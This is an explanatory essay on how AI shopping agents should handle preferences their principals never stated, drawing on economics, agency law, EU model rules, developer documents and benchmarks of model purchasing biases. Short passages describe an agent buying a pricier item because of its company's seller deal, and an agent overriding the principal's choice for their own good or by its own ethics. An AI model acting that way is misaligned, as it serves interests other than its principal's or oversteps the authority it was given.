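# How purchasing agents should represent preferences their principals never stated

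## What a purchasing agent is told and what it has to guess

A purchasing agent chooses and buys things on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Company buyers and personal shoppers are purchasing agents. A newer kind is an AI system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes an instruction in everyday language, searches shops, compares products and, if the principal allows it, fills the cart and pays. The instruction usually covers a product and perhaps a budget, but rarely how much the principal cares about quality, buying from a familiar seller, the conditions of production, or the risk that the parcel never arrives. Preferences like these are unstated preferences, meaning that they would affect which option the principal wants but are missing from the instruction. An agent that buys anything takes some position on them,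 even if only by ignoring them.

As of late 2026, many people use AI for shopping advice, but few let it pay. Visa (2026) reports that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research that found a similar gap. Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing firm Accenture Song, put agents' share of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday below 1% and said 10% was possible next year, according to *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That small share is growing quickly. Across the merchants that use Forter, a fraud-prevention company, agent orders over the same long weekend were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026) attributes 53% of the latest week's agent orders to Muse, a personal agent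 that Meta launched in September 2026, 19% to xAI's Grok and 18% to ChatGPT. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for a purchase that a person made directly, so people who delegate are not using agents only for small purchases.

Shops disagree about whether to let agents in. Amazon began blocking Muse on 21 September 2026, on the grounds that the agent did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. A week later Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, opened its checkout to agents working inside a shopper's browser, provided they show the shopper the order and the total and get permission before placing it. News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) recounts both moves. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) sees a commercial motive in refusals like Amazon's, since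 a retailer can sell a human visitor's attention to advertisers and pitch add-on purchases. Some blocks are accidental. Walmart wants orders from Muse, but a button meant to verify that a visitor is human was turning the agent away. The split limits what an agent can do for its principal. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that shoppers completed 59.7% of recent AI-assisted purchases on Amazon's own website, so the seller a principal knows best may well be one that an outside agent cannot use.

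### Utility, willingness to pay and what stands in for them

Options in a shop differ in their attributes: price, rating, seller, origin, delivery time and so on. Economists summarise what a person makes of a whole bundle of attributes in a single number, its utility, which is higher for the option the person prefers. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, start from the textbook model, in which a consumer picks the option with the highest utility from everything the budget allows. Real people do not choose as tidily as that, so economists often split utility in two:

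U = V + ε

Here V is the systematic part, which an observer can explain from the attributes, and ε is the remainder, which the observer cannot see or which is random. A purchasing agent should be somewhat wary of dismissing the remainder as noise. Suppose a person's records show that they paid $19 for coffee on a day when a similar bag cost $14. An observer who knows only the prices will attribute the extra $5 to ε, but the person may have had a good reason to pay it, such as knowing and trusting the roaster.

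Utility has no natural unit, but it can be expressed in money as willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give up for a stated improvement in one attribute. If someone would be equally happy with a bag rated 4.1 at $14 and an otherwise identical bag rated 4.5 at $18, they are willing to pay $4 for the better rating. Reusens and colleagues describe the maximum willingness to pay for a whole product as the price at which the consumer is indifferent between buying and not buying. Once every attribute has a dollar value, an agent can add up the values for each option, subtract its price and compare the results.

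But the agent never sees those figures. It has only evidence about them, and Reusens and colleagues list the usual kinds: the prompt, the conversation history, past behaviour and any available demographic information. Some of this evidence is stated preference, which a person expresses in words, such as a standing request for "decent coffee, nothing too expensive". Some is revealed preference, which an observer infers from the person's choices, such as six orders from one roaster. The request is vague about amounts. The orders are definite, but they don't show why the person kept going back, which may be out of loyalty, habit or a liking for the roaster's prices.

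An agent still needs some rule for choosing. When it cannot compute the principal's utility, it will use a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the principal wants, such as "the lowest price among coffees with a rating of at least 4". A programmer can write this objective in one line, and anyone can check whether the agent met it. How well it serves the principal depends on how much they care about what it leaves out.

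Reusens and colleagues treat all this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party hands a decision to another who has imperfect information and perhaps different aims. An AI agent's aims can differ from its principal's because the developer's design choices shape what the agent tends to buy. Lack of information would be a problem even for an agent whose only aim is to serve its principal, because it still has to know what the principal wants. The example below assumes such an agent.

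### How much a short instruction leaves open

The instruction "order more coffee, 1 kg" fixes a product and a quantity but leaves open the roast, grind, origin, seller, price and delivery speed, among other things. If the options differed in only five such ways, with three possibilities for each, the agent could make any of 243 different purchases (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and defend it as what it was told to do.

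Even a long instruction can leave the agent guessing. Each attribute the principal specifies cuts the number of purchases that fit the instruction by a factor of three, so they would have to specify all five to leave a single option. If no shop stocks that option, the agent has to know which requirement to give up first, and a list of requirements doesn't include that information. "Good quality and not too expensive" has the same defect. It mentions two attributes but not how to trade one against the other, so the agent cannot tell whether a better bag is worth another $5.

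Principals also cannot always supply the missing detail in advance. Visa built its benchmark for AI shopping around this difficulty. In one scenario, a customer who wants a television mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a third-party supplier, but not the budget, the video formats the set must support or the need to play games on it. Roberts (2026) explains in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the customer in these tests is itself an AI agent, which volunteers some of the needs on its list and withholds others. An agent passes only if it uncovers the requirements and then makes the right decision. The 22 models in the first round passed 57.2% of their runs.

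The design captures well the case where a shopper has a definite need but hasn't mentioned it. Cases where the shopper hasn't yet formed a preference are harder to test. Roberts points out that consumers often lack information and are not certain what they want. Someone who has never thought about whether a television should come with a 30-day return window has no preference for an agent to discover, and may form one only when asked.

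### The coffee order

The coffee instruction will serve as a worked example throughout, with three options on sale. All the figures in it are invented for illustration.

Option A costs $14, has a rating of 4.1 and comes from a seller the principal has never used, with a 10% chance that delivery fails. Option B costs $19, has a rating of 4.5 and comes from the roaster that filled the principal's last six orders, with a 1% chance that delivery fails. Option C costs $22 and has the same rating and chance of failure as Option B, but it comes from a different seller and carries fair-trade certification, a label for goods whose producers receive certain minimum terms.

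The principal has values that the agent cannot see. A kilogram of plain coffee is worth $30 to them. They would pay $4 more for the better rating, $3 more to stay with the familiar roaster and $2 more for the certification. A failed delivery costs them $20, a figure that covers the whole of the loss: the wait, the emails about a refund, the mornings without coffee. The net value of an option is then

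net value = worth of the coffee and its extras − price − (chance of failure × $20)

| Option | Worth to the principal | Price | Expected loss from failed delivery | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap, unknown seller | $30 | $14 | $2.00 | $14.00 |
| B: familiar roaster | $30 + $4 + $3 = $37 | $19 | $0.20 | $17.80 |
| C: fair-trade certified | $30 + $4 + $2 = $36 | $22 | $0.20 | $13.80 |

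B is the best purchase for this principal, by $3.80 over A and $4.00 over C. This calculation assumes that the values can simply be added, so that the better rating is worth $4 whoever the seller is. It also treats a 10% chance of losing $20 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $2, which suits someone who is indifferent to risk. Many people would pay more than $2 to avoid that chance.

B is the best choice because of the principal's values, which the instruction doesn't reveal. A second person might send the same message and have the same values, except that they would pay $7 for the certification. C's net value to them is $18.80, a dollar more than B's, so the agent should buy C. A third person might not care about ratings, roasters or labels. Their net values are $14.00 for A, $10.80 for B and $7.80 for C, so the agent should buy A, the cheap bag.

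The word "more" is weak evidence. It may mean "the same again", which would favour B, or only that the tin is empty. The six earlier orders are better evidence, if the agent can see them, but they show only that the principal found the roaster acceptable at the prices of the time. They don't reflect the $2 for certification if the principal never had the option of a certified coffee.

Small errors in these values can also change the agent's choice. Suppose the roaster's website blocks the agent, as Amazon's blocks Muse. The agent must now choose between A and C, which are 20 cents apart, and C would be better if the certification were worth more than $2.20 to the principal. To choose correctly, the agent would need to know the principal's tastes to within a few cents. But a wrong choice also matters less when the gap is small, and a principal who gets C instead of A loses only 20 cents.

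The safeguards now reaching the market do little to close the gap. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes OpenAI's Wallet, which lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets. A $25 limit would allow any of the three coffees. Shopify requires the buyer to see the order and approve the total, which protects against a purchase the buyer plainly does not want. But a principal shown one kilogram of coffee for $14 has every reason to approve it, and will not learn from that screen that B was available. Shoppers seem to want more than a final total. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* reports that in surveys from the United States, Australia and New Zealand, nearly nine in ten respondents wanted to see how agents make decisions, and about half would stop using them without that control.

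An agent facing the coffee order can fill the gap in four ways. It can infer the missing values from other evidence, for example by treating six orders from one roaster as a sign that the principal likes that roaster. It can ask a question or offer a trial choice to find out whether the certification is worth an extra $3. Economists call this elicitation when it is done methodically. The agent can apply a default, a rule settled beforehand for attributes it has no information about, such as "stay with the last seller unless the price has jumped". Or it can buy nothing and return the choice to the principal. In Visa's benchmark, this is the correct decision when no product on offer meets the customer's requirements.

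## What it means to represent someone who has said little

The coffee example gave the principal's values, so finding the right purchase took only arithmetic. With a real person, the agent must first work out what would make a purchase right. There are at least five possible answers.

An agent could follow the literal instruction and treat every purchase that fits it as equally good. It could buy what the principal would choose alone, with their usual knowledge, habits and patience, or what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts about each option. It could buy what they would endorse on reflection, which might change their wants as well as their beliefs. Or it could buy what makes them better off, whether or not they would ever agree. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes similar targets for AI systems in general.

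The further a target is from what the principal has said or done, the more the agent has to guess. Anyone can check a purchase against the wording of an instruction. A researcher can also let people shop for themselves and measure how often the agent picks the same thing, which is called the match rate. But there is no comparable record of what someone would have endorsed if they had reflected.

### Two awkward principals

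The targets often agree. Two cases pull them apart, both with invented figures.

The first principal has bought the same brand of ibuprofen for years. A box costs $9. The shop's own brand costs $4 and contains the same drug, in the same dose and quantity. The principal tells the agent to "get more ibuprofen".

The second principal often says, including to the agent, that coffee farmers deserve better pay. Their last six orders went to the familiar roaster (Option B, $19), even though the fair-trade bag (Option C, $22) was on sale each time. The instruction is "order more coffee, 1 kg".

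| Target | Ibuprofen | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Either box | A, B or C |
| What they would choose alone | The $9 brand | B |
| What they would choose if informed | The $4 box, if they wrongly believed the brand was stronger | B, unless new facts make the label worth much more to them |
| What they would endorse on reflection | Depends on whether they mind paying for a habit | C, if they conclude that they ought to pay |
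| What makes them better off | The $4 box, unless the familiar one reassures them | Probably B, since most of the benefit of certification goes to farmers |

What an agent should choose for the ibuprofen buyer depends mostly on why they buy the brand. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that the average US shopper chose national brands of headache remedy over store brands 26% of the time, and pharmacists only 9% of the time. That suggests many people would switch if they knew what pharmacists know, but some would not, since even pharmacists sometimes paid for the brand. An agent therefore can't assume that everyone who pays extra is making a mistake.

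The six orders don't show that the coffee buyer's concern for farmers is insincere. Suppose the buyer's other values match those in the original example. C is $3 more expensive than B and isn't from the familiar roaster, which is worth another $3 to them. They would choose C only if the certification were worth more than $6. Someone who values it at $5 cares about farmers but will still buy B every time. If the buyer had also refused a certified bag from the familiar roaster at $22, that would show they value the certification at less than $3.

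On reflection, this person might decide that they should have been buying C all along, or that a donation would help farmers more than a label does. An agent that buys C because it expects the first conclusion is spending the principal's money on a view they don't yet hold. If the agent instead aims at the principal's own welfare and reads "better off" narrowly, it would never buy certified coffee, even for a principal who would gladly pay $7 for the certification.

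### How agency law handles silence

Human agents also get short instructions, and courts have had to decide what those instructions allowed. The standard summary of the resulting US rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which judges often follow although it is not binding. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the basic test for actual authority is whether the agent, when acting, reasonably believes from what the principal has expressed that the principal wants them to act that way.

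An agent's authority extends beyond the principal's stated instructions, which lawyers call implied authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a set of teaching materials, quotes the section that covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account, even if nobody mentioned it. But an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books may not sign a purchase contract that also commits the principal to arbitrate old bullying claims against the seller, because a reasonable person would not think that an instruction to buy books covered that.

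Under the same section, an agent who knows what the principal means by certain words should read an unclear instruction that way. Otherwise, the agent should read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. So if the agent knows that "more ibuprofen" has always meant the $9 box, it probably means the $9 box this time, even if a stranger would mean something else by it. The six coffee orders also count as context. These readings go well beyond the literal instruction, but they still start from something the principal expressed. An agent has no authority to buy tea just because the agent thinks the principal would sleep better on it.

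Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent's authority to act on a past wish ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the roaster doubled its price overnight, six orders at the old price would do little to justify a seventh at the new one.

An agent can act within its authority and still make a bad purchase, because authority mainly determines whether the purchase binds the principal. Option A fits "order more coffee, 1 kg" and would probably be within an agent's authority, but it leaves this principal $3.80 worse off than B.

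The duty of loyalty also requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship, and to take no material benefit from a third party in the process. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty. If there were no deal, and the agent paid $450 because the user had had trouble with the cheaper seller, the same purchase might be right. Loyalty keeps the agent from choosing the more expensive option for its company's benefit, but a loyal agent may still lack the information about the user that would justify choosing it.

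The duty of loyalty also does not allow an agent to overrule the principal for the principal's own good. The American Law Institute's Restatement requires agents to comply with lawful instructions, and a principal's consent to otherwise disloyal conduct is valid only if the agent deals fairly and discloses the material facts. Section 8.11 adds a duty to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want. For the ibuprofen buyer, these rules suggest buying the usual box and mentioning the $4 one, or asking first if that takes little effort.

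Agency law fits software badly. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act, and an AI system is not a legal person. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the law deals with one principal and one agent at a time, but trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. One answer is to place the duty on the companies. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas like finance and health care. *Consumer Agents* (2026) considers holding some of those who help consumers to a fiduciary duty, the strict kind that trustees owe.

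In *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines a man called Bob who asks an agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent puts Bob's stated interests first and compares machines by his criteria. But most people in Bob's position have hardly any criteria for dishwashers, so the agent needs another source for them.

### The European model rules

European legal scholars have started from consumer control instead. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced rules, adopted on 15 April 2025, for AI applications that make purchases for consumers. The rules are a proposal for lawmakers and have no legal force.

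The European Law Institute's 2023 *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* treats whatever a digital assistant does as the act of the consumer who deployed it. To make that fair, the consumer must be able to approve or stop a contract before it binds them, set and review the parameters behind the assistant's decisions, and switch the assistant off. The Institute preferred letting consumers object to a contract over requiring them to approve it, because approving every purchase would defeat the purpose of automation.

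Parameters work well for preferences that people know they have. The report's examples are a spending limit, how often to buy, and which traders to use. An unstated preference is one for which the consumer has set no parameter. In another of the report's examples, a property platform's assistant finds flats for many users at once, most of whom want the second floor or higher. If the assistant tries to satisfy each person as fully as possible, users who stated no preference might get any floor. If it balances all the users against each other, those users get only first-floor flats. In the second case, the platform has treated their silence as indifference and used it to please everyone else, though some of them may never have thought about which floor they want.

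The final rules soften the consumer's responsibility. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits that responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Under the interim report, the consumer would normally have stayed bound and had a claim against the assistant's supplier. Article 6 of the final rules also requires a way to confirm or object to purchases, or to opt out. Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic.

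Article 22 would help someone whose assistant bought 100 kg of coffee. It would probably not help someone whose assistant bought Option A, since a cheap bag with a decent rating is well within what one might expect. The rules call the assistant a tool rather than an agent, but Sophia Tang, a law professor who commented on them at the webinar, doubted that the result differed much from that of agency theory. On this point the results are similar, since both protect the buyer against a wild departure from the instruction but not against a mediocre guess.

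Current EU law is vaguer still. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds little specific guidance on who should bear the loss when an AI agent buys the wrong product. Busch, who helped draft the model rules, wanted the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to close the most serious gaps. The European Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026, but the European Parliament and Council have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal, including a general ban on deceptive interfaces. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well the Act would protect people who buy through AI agents.

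### What developers ask of their models

For now, the documents that most directly influence an AI agent's behaviour are probably those its developer wrote, because developers use them in training.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to what the person immediately wants, the final goals behind the request, and the unstated background standards that a good response should meet. With the coffee order, the immediate desire is a kilogram of coffee, the final goal is presumably to have something good to drink in the morning, and a background standard might be that the parcel should arrive. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and to care about their long-term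 well-being without being paternalistic. Anthropic accepts a person's dependence on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection.

Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, a model should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. It should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of stopping to ask, and should not pursue goals beyond those its instructions imply. Whether an agent may still bring its own ethical concerns to a purchase is a separate dispute.

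Neither document picks one of the five targets. Both reject bare literalism, and both caution against an agent deciding that it knows better. In the ibuprofen case, they seem to support the same approach as agency law, which is to respect the habit and mention the cheaper box. They help less with the fair-trade coffee. A careful reader of either document could defend treating the principal's sympathy for farmers as a final goal, which should influence the purchase, or as a general opinion that the principal has never meant to spend money on.

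### Preferences that may not exist yet

Every target except the literal instruction and the principal's welfare seems to assume that the principal already has preferences that the agent can find. Reusens and colleagues, for example, write of "true user preferences". A long line of psychological research casts doubt on this assumption. If people form some preferences only when they face a choice, an agent that guesses one of these wrongly hasn't misread an existing preference.

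Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so which bet they seemed to prefer depended on the question. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) took such reversals as a sign that people often build their preferences while answering. An agent that asks "which would you rather have?" may therefore learn something different from one that asks "how much would you pay?"

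*Value Elicitation* (Fischhoff, 1991) sets out a range of possibilities. At one end, people have a ready answer to any question about their values; at the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new case. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) applies the idea to shopping, arguing that consumers often improvise a way of choosing, depending on the options in front of them and how much effort they want to make. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) builds on this work to model people who use AI shoppers.

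The best-known numbers come from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay, under a procedure that could lead to a real purchase. The digits carried no information about the products, yet students with above-median numbers gave values 57% to 107% higher than the rest. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

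The overall level of the students' valuations was arbitrary, but their comparisons between similar products made sense, which is the coherence in the title. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. If the same holds for coffee, a principal may know that they prefer a rating of 4.5 to one of 4.1 without having a settled view of whether the difference is worth $2 or $6.

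Later studies found smaller effects. *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability* (Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2010) found that irrelevant numbers moved people's valuations, though less among those who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A more than threefold gap like the one for the keyboard is therefore probably an extreme case. Still, studies have found an effect in the same direction often enough that an agent shouldn't treat a single stated dollar value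 as a measurement of a fixed preference.

How much this objection matters depends on the purchase. Even Bettman and colleagues accept that people can have firm preferences about things they know well. Someone placing a seventh order with the same roaster is more likely to have them than someone buying a first television. The objection is strongest when the principal is inexperienced, which is unfortunately also when they may be most inclined to delegate.

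Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a more radical reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They agree that preferences are a poor foundation, and argue that people construct them from their values, their reasons and the norms they accept. They also doubt that a single scale of utility can capture values that people find hard to compare. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. On this view, the agent still has something to represent when the principal has no ready-made preference. A good purchasing agent takes no secret commissions, avoids unreliable sellers and explains surprising choices, even if the principal has no dollar value in mind for anything.

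This seems right, but role standards are more useful for ruling out purchases than for choosing among those that remain. They count against Option A if a 10% chance of failed delivery is more than a careful buyer would accept. They don't help the agent choose between B and C, which are both respectable purchases. For that, the agent still has to estimate what this principal cares about and how much, or ask, at the risk that the question will help form the answer.

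### When the choice of target changes the purchase

An agent doesn't have to settle all these disputes before it buys coffee. The fair-trade sympathiser might value certification at nothing on a crude reading of their orders, at $2 if informed, and at $5 on reflection. Option C beats Option B only if they value certification above $6, so the agent should buy B in all three cases. Arbitrary values can be harmless for the same reason. If the wording of a question could move this person's answer anywhere between $1.50 and $5.25, the same 3.5-to-1 ratio as for the keyboard, the agent should still buy B.

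Without the familiar roaster, the choice between A and C again depends on whether the certification is worth $2.20, so the same disagreement matters. An agent that uses a value of zero buys A, and one that uses $5 buys C. Buying A costs the principal $2.80 if the true value is $5, and buying C costs them $2.20 if it is zero. These sums are small for one bag of coffee, but they add up on a repeat order.

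The gap between what someone would choose alone and what they would choose if informed can also change a purchase, as with the ibuprofen, where the difference is $5 a box. This gap is usually the easiest to close. Once the principal understands from the agent that the two boxes contain the same drug, their own choice is an informed one, at least on that point. If they still want the brand, the agent can stop bringing it up.

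Preferences a principal holds on reflection are harder to represent, because they may conflict with what the principal wants in the moment. Someone might tell an agent in January never to order energy drinks, then tell it in March to order a case. Agency law tends to favour the latest instruction, since authority depends on what the principal wishes when the agent acts. The agent can easily remind the principal of the January rule and let them decide which instruction stands. If the principal has never said what they want on reflection, the agent has very little basis for buying according to such a preference.

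An agent that aims at the principal's welfare will buy something different only if it is willing to go against what the principal would choose if they knew the facts. Agency law and the developers' documents both discourage that, so concern for the principal's welfare mostly affects what the agent points out before it buys.

The literal instruction permits A, B and C, so an agent that follows only its wording still needs a way to choose among them. If it chooses the lowest price, it buys A.

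## What current AI agents buy when no preference is stated

Some AI models tend to choose the lowest price. Others pay much more for a better rating, and a few take whatever the shop lists first. Researchers test this by giving a model an instruction that states no preference, varying the products on offer and recording what it picks. They often call the resulting pattern the model's preferences or tastes. These terms describe how the model's choices regularly respond to price, rating and other attributes, and need not imply that it wants anything.

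### Recovering a model's tastes from hotel bookings

The most detailed measurements so far come from hotel bookings. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models from eight developers on 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. Half the tasks offered two hotels and the rest offered three. Each hotel came with a card giving its price, star rating, guest review score, neighbourhood, cancellation terms and a few other details. Kireyev told the model only that it was booking a one-night stay and had to choose, and asked for a single letter in reply.

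Each time a hotel appeared, it had a new price from within its real range, so the same two hotels could come up with a small price gap or a large one. If a model switches hotels as the gap widens, the switch shows how much weight price carries in its choices. A logit choice model is a statistical method that turns many such switches into a weight for each attribute. For two options, A and B, Kireyev's version is

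Pr(A) = σ(c + f(price of A) − f(price of B) + γ · (x_A − x_B))

Pr(A) is the probability that the model picks A. The x terms hold every attribute except price, such as review score and stars, and γ holds their weights, so the last part adds up A's advantages in those attributes. The function f gives the effect of price, and Kireyev tries several forms, including a negative weight multiplied by the logarithm of the price, which makes a 10% discount count equally on a cheap room and an expensive one. The constant c captures any tendency to pick the option listed first. σ converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%.

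This method can't measure the preferences of a model that ignores the options. Kireyev therefore showed every task twice, with the order changed, and excluded any model that picked the earlier-listed hotel more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. Five of the 28 models were excluded, all of which picked the earlier-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. All five were small models that anyone can download and run, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Whoever orders the list largely decides what these models buy.

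Of the other 23 models, 20 gave precise enough weights on price and review score for Kireyev to work out their willingness to pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale:

willingness to pay = (weight on review score ÷ size of the weight on log price) × $250

The $250 is a typical price for a night. A model that chooses consistently has large weights on everything. Dividing one weight by the other cancels that out, so the ratio shows how the model trades quality against price.

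| Model | Weight on log price | Willingness to pay for one review point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | $1,071 |

The highest figure is about 16 times the lowest. These rates are for small improvements, so GPT-5.4's $107 means it would pay roughly $11 more for a room that scores a tenth of a point higher. The differences are also reflected in what the models spent on identical tasks. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

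More capable models chose more consistently, but neither capability nor developer predicted whether a model favoured price or quality. The smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models valued a review point almost five times as highly as the largest. A principal who switches to a cheaper version of the same agent may therefore get one that weighs price and quality differently and chooses less consistently.

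### The cheap and the popular

Agents' tendency to choose low prices is easier to see on whole websites. For *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), from the University of Notre Dame and IBM, built copies of six sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Google Flights. They set 14 everyday tasks for four agents: OpenAI's Operator and agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. In most runs, they also specified a value, such as tradition, or a preference, such as vegan food. In the baseline runs, they gave the agents only the task.

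In the baseline runs, the agents mostly bought from the lower end of the price range. On a scale from the cheapest product on the page (0th percentile) to the most expensive (100th), the headphones they bought averaged the 9th percentile, the milk the 28th and the shoes the 42nd. Every pair of headphones was in the cheapest quarter of the range, and so were half the shoes. When prices didn't help them choose, the agents relied on high ratings and similar signs of popularity. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards frugality and conformity.

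The evidence for this is thin. The researchers had only 55 usable baseline runs, just under four per task, so the headphones figure comes from only a few purchases. They also had no human shoppers for comparison, and many people with no particular needs would buy cheap headphones. Some pages showed discount badges, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent was responding to the price or the badge.

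A larger experiment suggests that an agent may look thrifty on one page and extravagant on another because price affects its choice more when ratings are equal. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, run with a testing system called ABxLab. In each trial, an agent had two product pages open in a web shop and had to put one product in the cart. The products were in the same category and had similar prices and ratings. GPT-5 was 61.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating, and 24.5 points more likely when it was the cheaper one. When the ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price rose to 75.5 points. For Llama 4 Maverick, it rose from 30.2 to 93.2 points.

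Many of these models seem to compare ratings first and use price to break ties. An agent like that will buy cheap milk when the options have similar ratings, but pay extra for a hotel with slightly better reviews. This behavior could reconcile the Notre Dame results with Kireyev's, though nobody has tested that explanation on the same agents.

The size of a difference between options also mattered less than one might expect. In a separate set of trials, Cherep and colleagues found that even doubling the price changed the models' choices only modestly, and they describe the models' responses as nearly binary. Such responses don't suit the coffee principal, who would pay $4 for the better rating but not $10.

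### Brands and sellers

The principal in the coffee example would pay $3 to stay with a familiar roaster. The models in these experiments had no information about their principals' past purchases, but some still favoured well-known brands.

Kireyev compared hotels from five large chains with independent hotels that had similar prices, stars and reviews. Of the 23 models that passed the position test, 11 were more likely to choose each of the five chains than a comparable independent. Location explained part of this, as the number fell to seven after adjusting for neighbourhood. GPT-5.4 especially favoured Wyndham, whose hotels had about 3.4 times the odds of being chosen as a comparable independent, even after this adjustment. Again, two models from the same developer were no more alike in their brand preferences than two from different developers.

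A retailer's name can affect what a model chooses even when the product is the same. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) presented models with identical products attributed to different online shops. In one set of comparisons, the models chose the Best Buy listing 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. This is somewhat sensible, since Best Buy is an electronics retailer. But the models presumably learned its reputation from their training text, and a principal who once had a bad experience returning a laptop there might see the store differently.

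The same researchers also tested choices between little-known sellers, using 59,375 snapshots of Amazon product pages from France, Germany and the United States. Each model chose among sellers of the same product, based on details such as price, delivery time and customer feedback. With no further guidance, GPT-4.1 Nano leaned towards highly rated sellers and chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price than the other models, while Mistral Nemo gave more weight to ratings and positive feedback.

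Amazon's BuyBox algorithm, which chooses a default seller, heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships itself. The models often chose differently because they gave more weight to price and ratings. Khan and colleagues see an opportunity here for agents that work for the shopper instead of the platform. That seems fair, although an agent that doesn't follow the platform's priorities may still lack information about its principal's preferences.

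### How the models compare with human buyers

To judge whether the hotel figures were high, Kireyev converted published research on human travellers to the same scale. Studies of how review scores affect hotel prices imply that a point is worth $2 to $22 on a $250 room. Studies of actual bookings give values from zero to about $61. The figures for all 20 models were above both ranges, with a median of $269.

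The comparison with people is loose because the human studies measured related but different things, and nobody has yet asked people to do the PriceBench tasks. Unlike a model in an experiment, people also spend their own money.

A second mock shop produced similar results on ratings but different results on price. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes ACES, a simulator that shows a model eight products in two rows of four. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick something that would suit "a typical person", and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. For a product with a small market share, a 1% price rise cut sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to published estimates for human shoppers.

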